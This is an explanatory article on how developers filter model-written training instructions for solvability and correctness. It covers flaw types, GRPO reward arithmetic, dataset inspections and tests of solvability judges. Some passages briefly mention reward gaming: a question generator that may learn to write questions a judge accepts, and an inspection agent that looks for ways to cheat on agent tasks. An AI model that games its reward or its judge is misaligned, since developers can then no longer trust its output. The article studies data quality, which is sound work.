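# Filtering Model-Generated Training Instructions for Solvability and Quality

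## How models write training instructions, and what can be wrong with one

An instruction dataset is a collection of tasks, questions and requests in ordinary language that developers use to train a language model to do what people ask. A model that has only learned to continue text does this badly, and training on instructions largely fixes the problem. People wrote most of the early datasets, but language models now write many of the instructions. Some of these are impossible to carry out as stated because a fact is missing or two conditions conflict. Others come with a wrong answer key. Developers therefore filter generated instructions before training. But filters also make mistakes, and they shrink the dataset, so it is not obvious in advance whether a smaller, cleaner set will train a better model than a larger one with more errors.

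*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) defines instruction data as a set of instructions, each with at least one input and one output. Given the instruction *I* and the input *X*, a model *M* should produce the output *Y*, or *M(I, X) = Y*. If the instruction is to sort a list, the input is the list and the output is the sorted list. The input can also be empty, as with "Write an essay about school safety". Alternatively, "school safety" could be the input to a more general instruction to write an essay on a given topic.

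Instruction data is expensive when people write it. Wang and colleagues point out that annotators need creativity to think of new tasks and expertise to solve them, and that people tend to come up with familiar kinds of task. *WizardLM* (2023) adds that human-written instructions tend to be easy, possibly because few annotators are experts and writing hard tasks is tiring. Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, reproduce a price comparison for a simpler job, producing sentences labelled as positive or negative in sentiment. Human labelling of 3,000 sentences cost $221 to $300 and took about 1,000 minutes. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, produced as many for $14.37 in about 46 minutes. However, a classifier reached 88% accuracy after training on the 3,000 human-labelled sentences and only 76% after training on 6,000 from GPT-3.

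### The Self-Instruct loop

In December 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced the procedure that made generated instructions popular. They started with a pool of 175 seed tasks that they and their labmates wrote by hand. At each step, a program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by humans and two generated in earlier rounds, and printed them as a numbered list under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". The list ended at "Task 9:". GPT-3 served as the generator, the model that writes the instructions, and continued the list with new tasks.

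GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction, usually starting with the input. In classification tasks, this order skewed the data toward one label. For example, when the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote sentences without any. The researchers therefore reversed the order for classification tasks, so that GPT-3 wrote a label first and then an input to fit it.

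The filter then admitted a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. (ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them.) Further rules removed instructions with words such as "image" or "graph", instructions of extreme length, outputs that only repeated the input, and examples that gave different outputs for the same input. The resulting dataset had 52,445 instructions with 82,439 input-output examples and cost about $600.

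Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 on this data. Its ROUGE-L score on 119 unseen language tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations and private user data, scored 40.8.

The method worked even though it barely checked whether tasks made sense. The ROUGE-L rule removes repetition, and most of the other rules remove malformed text. Only the keyword rule relates to solvability. It uses word matching to filter out tasks such as describing a picture, which a text-only model cannot do.

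### Rewriting instructions to make them harder

Self-Instruct gave its users little control over difficulty. Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM*, took existing instructions and had ChatGPT rewrite them. Five of its six prompts made an instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or attaching a more complicated input such as a block of data. The sixth produced a new, rarer task in the same domain. A program picked one of the six at random for each instruction in each round. The prompts for harder versions limited ChatGPT to making the task "a bit harder" and adding at most 10 to 20 words, and required the result to be reasonable.

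Four rounds of rewriting turned 52,000 Self-Instruct-style instructions into about 250,000. After each round, an "eliminator" removed failed rewrites and put the originals back to be rewritten again. A rewrite failed if ChatGPT judged that it added nothing to the original, if it had copied phrases such as "rewritten prompt" from the rewriting prompt, or if the response to it consisted only of punctuation and common function words. It also failed if the response contained "sorry" and was under 80 words.

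The rule about "sorry" is an early solving check, a filter that judges an instruction by what happens when a model attempts it. The check is weak because an impossible task passed if ChatGPT gave it a long, confident answer. A rewriter that adds constraints has many chances to produce an impossible task, because each new condition has to be compatible with all the earlier ones and nothing in the procedure tests this.

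The instructions still produced good results. The researchers trained WizardLM, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, on 70,000 of them and compared it with Vicuna, which was trained on 70,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT. Human judges preferred WizardLM by 12.4 percentage points on a test set the researchers had built to contain more hard tasks, and by 3.8 points on Vicuna's own test set.

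Newer procedures have replaced both of these but keep their outline. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) have the generator reason at length about two seed questions, write a new question, and solve it in the same pass to produce the answer key. They find that even the strongest models still generate some instructions that are ill-defined or unanswerable.

Much of the recent work concerns agents, models that act over many steps through tools such as a web browser or a code editor. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists about 85,000 agent tasks, nearly two thirds of which have prompts written by models. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) finds the same reliance on synthetic data in the technical reports of five model families, and notes that the developers release neither the data nor a detailed account of how they made it. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a pipeline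 that filters documents on scientific topics and then converts them into tasks with reference answers. DeepSeek also trains its model to construct tasks, rewarding it for their difficulty and correctness. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that ability "remains far from perfect".

### Four flaws

A flawed instruction leaves out necessary details, contradicts itself, depends on something that isn't provided, or is paired with a wrong reference answer (the stored answer a program uses to mark attempts).

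"Find the area of a right triangle with one leg of 3" is underspecified because it lacks the information needed to determine a single answer. The area is half the product of the legs, and the other leg can have any length, so any positive number could be the answer. Allowing many answers is not a flaw in itself. An essay on school safety can also take endless forms, but a writer can produce an acceptable one without more information.

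A right triangle with legs 3 and 4 and perimeter 15 cannot exist, because the legs force a hypotenuse of 5 and therefore a perimeter of 12. A perimeter of 15 would require a third side of 8, and sides of 3, 4 and 8 do not form a triangle. But if the question is about the area, a solver (a model that attempts the instruction) can halve the product of the legs and get 6, a normal-looking answer, without using the perimeter.

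An instruction can depend on something absent, as "Summarise the attached report" does when there is no report. The wording is fine, and attaching the file makes the instruction sound, so one can only judge it together with everything else the model will see. Self-Instruct was prone to this flaw because GPT-3 wrote the instruction before the input existed. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the instruction is to find out an author's attitude towards working part-time, but there is no passage. GPT-3 made one up in the output field and then wrote that its author seemed to be positive.

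The remaining flaw is in the stored answer rather than the instruction. "Find the area of a right triangle with legs 3 and 4" is a sound question, but if the generator didn't halve the product and stored 12, the program will mark the correct answer, 6, wrong. A reader who sees only the question can't detect this error.

Agent tasks have more parts that can be flawed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* treats a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system, and counts it as correct only if there is no critical flaw among them. After several agents have attempted a coding task, a separate inspection agent looks for faults in the environment, factual errors, ways to cheat, and mismatches between the task description and the grading criteria. For example, if a test looks for a particular file name that the description never mentions, the description doesn't give the programmer enough information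 to pass.

### Copying an answer, and earning a reward

The effect of a flawed instruction depends partly on how developers use it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model being trained, called the student, learns to reproduce a given answer piece by piece. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes several training methods in a common notation, in which SFT gives every answer a weight of 1, so a bad answer counts as much as a good one.

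In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the student makes its own attempts instead of copying an answer, and an automatic check rewards those that succeed. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which replaced the usual reward model, a neural network that scores answers, with a verification function. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the approach famous. Its mathematics problems required a final answer in a fixed format, so a rule could compare it with the reference answer, and its programming problems came with test cases. One version, R1-Zero, skipped SFT, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

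For each question, R1-Zero produced 16 attempts. The training algorithm, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others on the same question. It takes the attempt's reward, subtracts the average reward of the group, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

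Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for attempt *i*, *G* is the number of attempts, and *A<sub>i</sub>* is the group-relative advantage. Training makes attempts like *i* more likely if *A<sub>i</sub>* is positive and less likely if it is negative.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a simple reward of 1 for an answer equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts match. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each match has an advantage of about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58. If only one attempt matches, its advantage is about +3.87 and the others get about −0.26. Now suppose the reference answer for the area of the triangle with legs 3 and 4 is wrongly given as 12. If 15 attempts correctly answer 6 and one forgets to halve, training slightly discourages each correct answer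 and strongly reinforces the wrong one.

Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for part of that size. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised this division for weighting questions unequally according to their difficulty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the weight on a small improvement is exactly 1/√(*p*(1−*p*)), where *p* is the pass rate, the share of attempts that pass the check. The weight is 2 at a pass rate of one half and about 4.1 at one in sixteen, and it grows without limit as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* omits the division and uses only the reward minus the group's mean.

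### Solvable, solved, and useful

Three properties of an instruction are easily confused: whether it can be carried out as stated, whether a particular model succeeds at it, and whether training on it improves the student.

An instruction is solvable if it can be done at all. The problem about the triangle with perimeter 15 is unsolvable for any model. One can only estimate from attempts whether a given model can solve a task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* kept the general agent tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 tries, which left 4,417. A task with no success in 100 tries may be impossible, or it may be sound but very hard. Yu and colleagues face the same ambiguity when they discard questions on which the solver's most common answer differs from the answer key, because either the key is wrong or the question is too difficult.

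A high pass rate can also be misleading. If the impossible triangle has a reference answer of 6, a solver that ignores the perimeter will match it every time, and the pass rate would make the task look like one of the most reliable in the dataset.

Usefulness is a separate property that depends on the student and the training method. *RePO* (2025) notes that if all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes almost nothing to training. This happens when the student always fails or always succeeds. The sound version of the triangle question is therefore of almost no use in RLVR for a student that already knows how to find an area. In SFT, the same question would still have its weight of 1. Wang and colleagues thought that even many of their flawed examples could give useful guidance, since most had the right format or were partly correct.

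Usefulness also changes during training, since the student may solve a question half the time one week and every time the next. Solvability stays fixed, but each attempt adds evidence about it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that whenever a task enters a new training run, DeepSeek uses the new attempts as evidence to audit the task again.

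## Inspections of generated datasets: how many instructions are flawed, and why

In 2022, Wang and colleagues checked the quality of Self-Instruct's generated data by randomly sampling 200 instructions and picking one input-output example for each. One member of the team labeled the sample. 92% of the instructions described a valid task, 79% had an appropriate input, and 58% had a correct output. Only 54% had all three.

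Nearly half of the examples therefore had a flaw, but most of the tasks themselves were fine. Invalid tasks and bad inputs account for at most 29% of the sample, even if they never occurred together, so at least another 17% had a sound task and input but a wrong output. When the researchers had a later InstructGPT model rewrite every output and trained GPT-3 on the new versions, the resulting model did 10% better in human evaluation. Some of that gain may have come from better writing rather than fewer errors.

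GPT-3 is a very weak generator by today's standards, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. In *InfoSynth*, Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write Python problems by altering or combining existing ones. They checked 100 problems by hand from each of six sets. Depending on the set, 96% to 98% of the problems had a correct solution and correct tests that matched the description. The researchers made these problems to test models rather than train them, but training sets are made with similar procedures.

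However, these were only the problems that had passed a filter. GPT-4o wrote a solution and tests for each problem, a program ran the solution against the tests, and GPT-4o then had several rounds to repair them. The filter discarded any problem whose solution still failed. One set contained easier, similar and harder variants of problems from MBPP, a collection of simple Python exercises written by people, and 539 of its 1,002 problems passed. When the prompts asked only for harder variants, 219 of 1,007 passed. In a set that started from problems on LeetCode, a site for practising coding interviews, 163 of 997 passed. (The paper labels these figures as problems removed, but its accuracy percentages are only correct if they are problems kept.) A discarded problem isn't necessarily flawed, since the description may be fine and the solution wrong.

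Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoDiQ*, counted the reasons for rejecting generated questions. Their procedure starts with a simple mathematics or coding question and prompts a model up to eight times with "Can you make it more difficult?" After each round, a solvability judge, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, assesses whether the new question can be solved. The procedure stops if the judge rejects the question or if the question has become easier. The researchers grouped the recorded reasons with a clustering program, merged related groups by hand, and classed 26,122 failures as unsolvable.

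| Reason for failure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing definition or information | 8,630 | 33.0% |
| Conflicting constraints or logic | 8,142 | 31.2% |
| Computationally infeasible | 1,948 | 7.5% |
| Missing implementation details | 1,926 | 7.4% |
| No suitable algorithm or structure | 1,285 | 4.9% |
| Overly complex | 1,104 | 4.2% |
| Requires a specific capability | 726 | 2.8% |
| Ambiguous rules or parsing | 611 | 2.3% |
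| Number-theoretic constraints | 566 | 2.2% |
| Other | 1,184 | 4.5% |

Missing information and conflicting constraints account for almost two thirds of the cases. But about a fifth of the cases (those that were infeasible, had no suitable algorithm, were too complex or required a specific capability) may have been too hard rather than flawed.

Three experts with PhDs also read a sample of accepted and rejected questions. They found flaws in 18% of the accepted questions and agreed with 90% of the rejections. The paper gives the sample size as 200 in the main text and 300 in the appendix.

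### Questions written without solving them

Some instructions are flawed because a generator can write a question without working out the answer. This is visible in *InfoSynth*, where GPT-4o must also write a solution and tests. Among the discarded combinations of problems, Garg and colleagues often found a correct solution alongside tests whose expected outputs were wrong.

The same thing happened with numerical tasks such as computing Delannoy numbers, which count the paths across a grid that use only steps right, up and diagonally. The rule is easy to program, but a test needs a specific value, such as 63 for a three-by-three grid, and GPT-4o had to produce that value before any code ran. In a training set, an error in the value would attach a wrong reference answer to a sound question.

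Solving a problem also reveals what its description leaves out. Suppose a description asks for the largest number in a list, and one of the tests uses an empty list. A solver could reasonably return "None" or −1, but the test accepts only one. To fix this, Garg and colleagues gave a model each description and its tests, and asked it to add to the description only the edge cases that a solver couldn't infer.

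This rewriting raised the accuracy of most solvers by 5 to 15 percentage points. For example, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini went from 58% to 70% on the set with mixed variants of MBPP. Many of the earlier failures therefore probably came from missing information rather than a lack of skill. The effect was smaller on one set based on LeetCode, where changes ranged from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 8. Rewriting the original MBPP problems also raised accuracy, by 3 points for o4-mini and 8 for GPT-4.1-mini, so people leave out edge cases too.

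### Constraints that clash

The usual way to make an instruction harder is to add a condition or combine it with another instruction. *InfoSynth* includes an example of how this can go wrong. The first problem was to rotate a list to the right by a given number of steps, and the second was to find the largest sum that avoids three consecutive elements. GPT-4o combined them into the task of rotating a list by a given number of steps while ensuring that no three consecutive elements add up to more than a threshold.

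But the number of steps already determines the rotated list. If the list is 5, 5, 5 and the threshold is 10, no rotation can meet the condition, and the instruction doesn't say what to return instead. Each half of the instruction makes sense on its own, and the flaw only appears when one tries to satisfy both. Garg and colleagues present the task simply as an illustration of their method.

Problems made by combining already combined problems were especially common among the discards. According to Garg and colleagues, GPT-4o tended to handle the constraints one at a time instead of together. When its code failed, it kept fixing syntax and minor edge cases without reconsidering its approach. They give no counts for these patterns. Some of the discarded combinations may have been sound problems that GPT-4o couldn't solve.

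Developers can rule out conflicts they foresee. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (UTU Team, 2025) describes a procedure that adds constraints to ordinary requests. Some constraints come from templates that a program can check, and a fixed rule excludes incompatible pairs. For example, a constraint on how the first paragraph starts can conflict with one that puts something around the entire reply. Other constraints concern style or meaning, such as writing in the tone of Confucius, and a model judges whether a response meets them.

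The UTU Team then generated responses and dropped those that failed the checks, along with their instructions. Unreasonable constraints and nonsensical requests still got through. One instruction asked for a very short response but also for four sections. These are compatible, since each section could be a single line, but it is hard to tell what a user would want. The team sorted the remaining problems into seven types and wrote prompts for a model to check the instructions again.

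Conditions are more likely to clash as more are added. Peng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of their judge, six strategies for adding difficulty. It averaged 5.8 rounds of rewriting without the solvability check and 2.4 with it. As the questions got harder, the share that were solvable fell steeply for small models but stayed high for the much larger GLM-4.6.

Training the generator can also help. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on 1,173 cases where it had failed to produce a valid, harder question, and gave no reward for unsolvable questions. The trained generator averaged 3.4 rounds with the check on. But the reward depended on the same kind of model judgment as the check, so the generator may partly have learned to write questions the judge accepts.

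### Problems at the edge of the generator's ability

Developers want problems that are hard for the student model. If the generator is the same model, or no stronger, it is least able to write those problems correctly.

In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026) deliberately targeted such weak spots. They had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, attempt each problem in the MATH benchmark five times, and kept those it always got wrong. A second model proposed hypotheses about which skills those problems had in common and scored each hypothesis by how well it predicted failure. Llama then wrote new problems based on the best hypotheses. On problems about modular arithmetic, divisibility and properties of integers, its accuracy was 45%, versus 77% on MATH.

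Llama also wrote more flawed problems when the hypothesis described its weaknesses more accurately. Fu and colleagues removed the invalid, incorrect, incomplete and ambiguous ones, and used three stronger models and manual checks to establish the answers. They don't report how many problems they removed, so the increase in flawed problems is only an observation. Some flawed problems may also have remained and contributed to the low accuracy.

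Self-play keeps a generator near this edge throughout training. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) start with two copies of one model: a challenger, which writes mathematics questions, and a solver, which answers them. Nobody supplies reference answers. Instead, the solver attempts each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If *p̂* is the share of attempts that give this answer, the challenger's reward, before a deduction for repetitive questions, is

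$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The reward is 1 if five of the ten attempts agree with the label and 0 if all ten do. This favours questions that are difficult for the solver, but a flawed question can split the answers just as well. For example, the challenger might ask for the area of a right triangle with legs 3 and 4 and an impossible perimeter of 15. If five attempts answer 6 and five say that no such triangle exists, the challenger gets the full reward.

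The solver then trains on the voted labels, and the challenger has to find questions that are hard for the improved solver. According to VentureBeat, the accuracy of the labels, measured against a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first iteration to 63% in the third. The solver's mathematics scores also eventually declined, after the first iteration for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and after the third for one with 4 billion. Worse labels are one possible explanation, but Huang and colleagues do not establish the cause.

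Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AERO*, argue that agreement among a model's answers is a poor substitute for correctness, because a model with a mistaken belief will repeat the mistake, and training on the wrong label that wins the vote can then strengthen it.

Some of the wrong labels probably belong to sound questions that the solver answered incorrectly, but the student trains against a wrong reference answer either way.

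### What inspections miss

Most of these samples are small. Wang and colleagues' 54% comes from 200 examples, so its margin of error is about 7 percentage points. If 97 out of 100 problems pass, the true share could plausibly be between about 92% and 99%. Fu and colleagues tested only 20 problems per hypothesis, so each problem moved the accuracy by 5 points. A larger sample would not correct for an inspector's own standards, and Self-Instruct had only one inspector, who had helped create the data.

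Whether a problem counts as flawed depends on what the inspector checks. Suppose a test uses an empty list, which the problem description never mentions. An inspector who checks only whether the test contradicts the description could pass the problem, even though a solver who guesses the wrong return value will fail the test.

Hard problems are especially difficult to inspect. Peng and colleagues found that the questions their judge wrongly rejected were logically sound but beyond its reasoning ability. They also describe in detail a rejection they consider correct, in which the task is to count the subsequences of a list whose sum leaves certain remainders when divided by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, and whose length leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8.

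This task is solvable, though it may be unsuitable for a programming contest. The paper calls it unsolvable for two reasons. The first is that a standard program would need about 1.8 billion operations for a list of 100,000 numbers, which is too slow for a contest, but a slow program can still be correct. The second is that the expected count is below one for lists of up to 14 numbers, so the answer would usually be zero. Zero is a valid answer, and by the same estimate a list of 30 numbers would have about 58,000 qualifying subsequences. Counting the task as unsolvable makes the generator look worse than it is.

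The share of flawed instructions doesn't measure how much they harm the student model. Peng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on questions from their dataset, in three stages of increasing difficulty, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 63.1% to 70.6%. Training on the original, easier questions raised it only to 64.3%. The model improved even though the experts' estimate implies that nearly a fifth of the generated questions were unsound. One possible reason is that Qwen3-32B graded the answers without a fixed answer key and gave high marks for correctly recognising that a problem was unsolvable. With a stored answer, the same questions could have rewarded the student for ignoring the flaw.

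## Tests of judges that read an instruction for missing information and contradictions

Experts can't read a million generated questions, so developers often use a solvability judge like the one in *CoDiQ*. The judge can accept a flawed instruction or reject a sound one. False rejections are easy to overlook because people rarely look through discarded data.

### The ScaleQuest filter

*Unleashing LLM Reasoning Capability via Scalable Question Synthesis from Scratch* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a solvability judge that later researchers adopted and tested. The judge is part of ScaleQuest, a procedure for producing mathematics questions cheaply with small models. Ding, Shi and colleagues briefly trained two 7-billion-parameter models that were good at solving problems, each on about 15,000 questions without solutions. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, the models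 then wrote 2 million new questions in total.

A program then removed questions containing non-English characters (20.1%), the solvability judge removed 19.4%, and a difficulty filter removed 9.2% for being too easy, leaving about 1 million questions. That total fits best if each percentage is a share of the original 2 million. If so, the judge rejected about a quarter of the questions that reached it.

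The judge was Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. It was prompted to act as a mathematics teacher and consider whether the text was a mathematics problem and whether the given conditions were enough to solve it. It had to reason step by step and end with "Yes" or "No". The prompt also included a suggestion to try solving the problem first, so the judge could base its answer on an attempted solution as well as on reading the text.

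For each remaining question, a model wrote five solutions, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. Very few solutions lacked a final answer. Ding and colleagues took this as a sign that most of the remaining questions were solvable, but a model can also give a final answer to an impossible question.

Checking solvability and difficulty cost $143 of the $681 total, almost three times as much as writing the questions. Writing and scoring the solutions cost $468, or about 47 cents per thousand questions answered. The two checks saved more than they cost, because they removed roughly 570,000 questions that would have cost about $270 to answer and score.

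Ding and colleagues also trained the generators to write better questions in the first place. They had another model rewrite 10,000 generated questions, choosing at random whether to make each one more solvable or more difficult. They then trained the generator to prefer the rewritten version, *y<sub>w</sub>*, to the original, *y<sub>l</sub>*, by minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

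*π* is the probability that the generator writes a given question, and *π*<sub>0</sub> is that probability before this stage of training. The logistic function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant. Both log ratios start at 0. The loss falls as the rewritten question becomes more likely relative to the original.

This only helps if the rewritten question is sound. One example in the paper starts with 15 numbers that average 32 and asks which additional number would raise the average to 34. The answer is 64. The harder version also asks for the standard deviation of all 16 numbers, which the averages don't determine. If this pair was in the training data, it trained the generator to prefer an underspecified question to a sound one.

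GPT-4o, using the same prompt as the filter, judged a larger share of questions solvable after this training. The increase could partly reflect the judge's biases. In a small evaluation, people rated 40 ScaleQuest questions at 4.0 out of 5 for reasonableness, compared with 4.3 for the human-written MATH dataset and 4.5 for GSM8K, which contains primary-school word problems. The paper separately tests the two stages of generator training and the choice of solutions, but not the solvability judge.

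### How many sound problems the filter rejects

Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *FLAMES*, tested the judge on 500 human-written problems from MATH, nearly all of which should be solvable. It accepted 349 of them (69.8%).

| Difficulty level | Problems | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 43 | 37 | 86.0% |
| 2 | 90 | 75 | 83.3% |
| 3 | 105 | 81 | 77.1% |
| 4 | 128 | 88 | 68.8% |
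| 5 (hardest) | 134 | 68 | 50.7% |

The filter therefore also makes a dataset easier. Level 5 problems made up 27% of the 500 problems but only 19% of those that passed. ScaleQuest also has a separate filter that removes the easiest questions, whereas this one tends to remove harder ones.

The same judge accepted only about 70,000 of 150,000 generated problems, but this is weak evidence of how many were flawed. Assuming the judge caught every flaw, only about 8% of the problems would be flawed if they were as hard as level 5, and about 39% if they were as hard as level 3. Seegmiller and colleagues also found that filtering out the rejected problems made the student worse.

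A worked example shows how much false rejections matter. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 generated instructions are flawed, and that the judge catches 80% of these but also rejects 30% of the sound ones. It removes 160 flawed instructions and 240 sound ones, which leaves 40 flawed and 560 sound. In general, if *q* is the flawed share before filtering, *c* the share of flawed instructions that the judge catches, and *r* the share of sound ones that it rejects, the flawed share afterwards is

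$$q' = \frac{q(1-c)}{q(1-c) + (1-q)(1-r)}$$

In the example, *q'* is 40/600, or 6.7%, down from 20%. But the developer has also lost 30% of the sound instructions, and three out of five rejected instructions were sound.

The share of rejections that are mistaken depends heavily on how many of the instructions are flawed. If 800 of the 1,000 instructions were flawed, the same judge would reject 640 flawed and 60 sound ones, so 91% of its rejections would be right. The experts who reviewed *CoDiQ*'s judge agreed with 90% of its rejections, but this alone doesn't show that the judge rarely rejects sound questions. They saw only a sample of its decisions on questions that a model had repeatedly made harder, many of which were probably flawed.

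### Listing the conditions and checking them in stages

The judge in *FLAMES* was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the successor to ScaleQuest's judge. It is a small model, and a better one might reject fewer sound problems. Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested the same model alongside much stronger ones in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*.

They also designed a judge that works in stages. It first splits a question into its smallest separate conditions and its goal. For the impossible triangle, the conditions are the right angle, the legs of 3 and 4 and the perimeter of 15, and the goal is to find the area. Prompts to a model then check five things:

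1. The text is a genuine question, without stray instructions such as "please rewrite" and without the answer.
2. The spelling, grammar and mathematical notation are clean.
3. Each condition is valid on its own. A negative area would fail.
4. All the conditions can hold together.
5. The conditions are enough to reach the goal.

The triangle fails the fourth check. A question must pass all five checks, so small error rates add up. For example, if each check independently rejected 3% of sound questions, together they would reject about 14%.

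To test the judge, the researchers had five models of different sizes write 10,000 questions. Eight mathematics experts labelled a selection of these, with at least two reading each question. The resulting test set, ValiMath, has 1,299 sound questions and 848 flawed ones. The flaws are mistakes from the models' attempts to write good questions, not errors added on purpose.

The table below compares a single prompt with the staged procedure. The percentages follow from the scores Shen and colleagues published, and the last three columns apply them to the batch of 1,000 instructions, 200 of them flawed.

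| Judge | Flawed caught | Sound rejected | Sound kept | Flawed kept | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single prompt | 46% | 24% | 607 | 108 | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, staged | 46% | 31% | 554 | 107 | 16.2% |
| o4-mini, single prompt | 69% | 24% | 611 | 63 | 9.3% |
| o4-mini, staged | 69% | 14% | 688 | 62 | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, single prompt | 70% | 31% | 551 | 59 | 9.7% |
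| DeepSeek-R1, staged | 84% | 31% | 551 | 32 | 5.5% |
| Three models, staged, all must accept | 91% | 38% | 492 | 18 | 3.5% |

The 7B model is a poor judge. It missed more than half of the flawed questions, and the staged procedure only made it reject more sound ones. It also had trouble following the required format, and in 377 of 2,147 cases with the single prompt, the researchers needed GPT-4o to work out its verdict. A filter that treats an unclear verdict as a "No" would reject sound questions because of formatting alone.

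A stronger model catches many more flaws, but with a single prompt it doesn't necessarily reject fewer sound questions. DeepSeek-R1 rejected 31% of the sound questions, more than the 7B model did. The staged procedure nearly halved false rejections by o4-mini, the other stronger model, without changing how many flaws it caught. With the same procedure, DeepSeek-R1 caught more flaws but rejected as many sound questions as before.

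However, false rejections would probably be less common in an ordinary batch. To save the experts' time, the researchers first had Qwen2.5-72B judge the questions, then aimed for a selection in which it had judged three quarters to be flawed. The experts nevertheless found that 60.5% of the final set was sound. The set therefore contains unusually many sound questions that a model is likely to misjudge as flawed, and it may be particularly hard for models related to Qwen2.5-72B.

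The results on MATH don't have this problem, but the 7B model was the only judge tested there. According to Seegmiller and colleagues, that model solves 83.6% of MATH problems but accepted only 69.8% of the sample, so it must have rejected some problems that it could solve. Its weakness at mathematics is therefore only part of the reason for its rejections. A stronger solver might still reject sound problems, though probably fewer of the hard ones.

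Shen and colleagues also removed the checks one at a time with o4-mini as the judge. Based on their scores, the language check caught an estimated 120 flawed questions that the other checks missed and rejected only about 5 sound ones. The contradiction check caught about 41 such flawed questions and rejected about 24 sound ones. The completeness check rejected more sound questions (about 37) than such flawed ones (about 33).

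A large part of the benefit thus came from catching bad spelling and notation, which often leave a question solvable. Missing information was harder to judge. This makes sense because a judge can find a contradiction by comparing two conditions, but to confirm that nothing is missing, it has to work out how to get from the conditions to the answer.

*ReverseMath* (2026) therefore asks its judge to produce an answer too. The method hides a value in an existing problem and makes it the unknown, so the reference answer is already known. For example, "Find the area of a right triangle with legs 3 and 4" could become "A right triangle has an area of 6 and one leg of 3. Find the other leg." The judge returns an answer, a code for a problem with no unique answer, or a code for a problem that reveals the hidden value. A program accepts the problem only if the judge's answer matches the hidden value.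 If the new question instead gave the area and the hypotenuse and asked for "a leg", both 3 and 4 would be correct, and the judge should return the code for no unique answer.

### Contradictions planted on purpose

Expert labels are expensive, and experts can disagree. Many researchers instead add flaws to sound instructions, so they know in advance which ones are flawed and why.

In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with ordinary writing tasks. They wrote 100 requests, and GPT-4o added constraints to each on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then wrote constraints that conflicted with these, and human annotators corrected the results. In one example, an email must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. The researchers produced 864 contradictory instructions by adding one conflict at a time to the end of a request.

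Eighteen models judged whether each instruction contained a conflict. Their F1 scores combine the share of conflicts that a model finds with the share of its reported conflicts that are real. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 67 when half the instructions contain a conflict, so Gemini 1.5 Flash's score of 67.1 shows almost no ability to tell instructions with conflicts from those without. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters scored even lower.

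Conflicts between different kinds of constraint were harder to detect. Qwen2.5-32B scored 93.8 on conflicts over content, but 39.4 on conflicts between a required phrase and a rule about keywords. Detecting the second kind requires checking the words of the phrase against the rule instead of comparing two similar statements.

Models that can find a conflict often don't point it out unless prompted to. In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-4o simply wrote a response 97.5% of the time when an instruction had one or two conflicts. The researchers then added a prompt that told models to look for conflicts and ask for clarification. With this prompt, GPT-4o flagged 96% of the instructions with one conflict, but also 40% of those with none. Across the four models tested this way, the false alarm rate ranged from 22% to 53%. A developer who used such a prompt as a filter would lose a large share of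 sound instructions.

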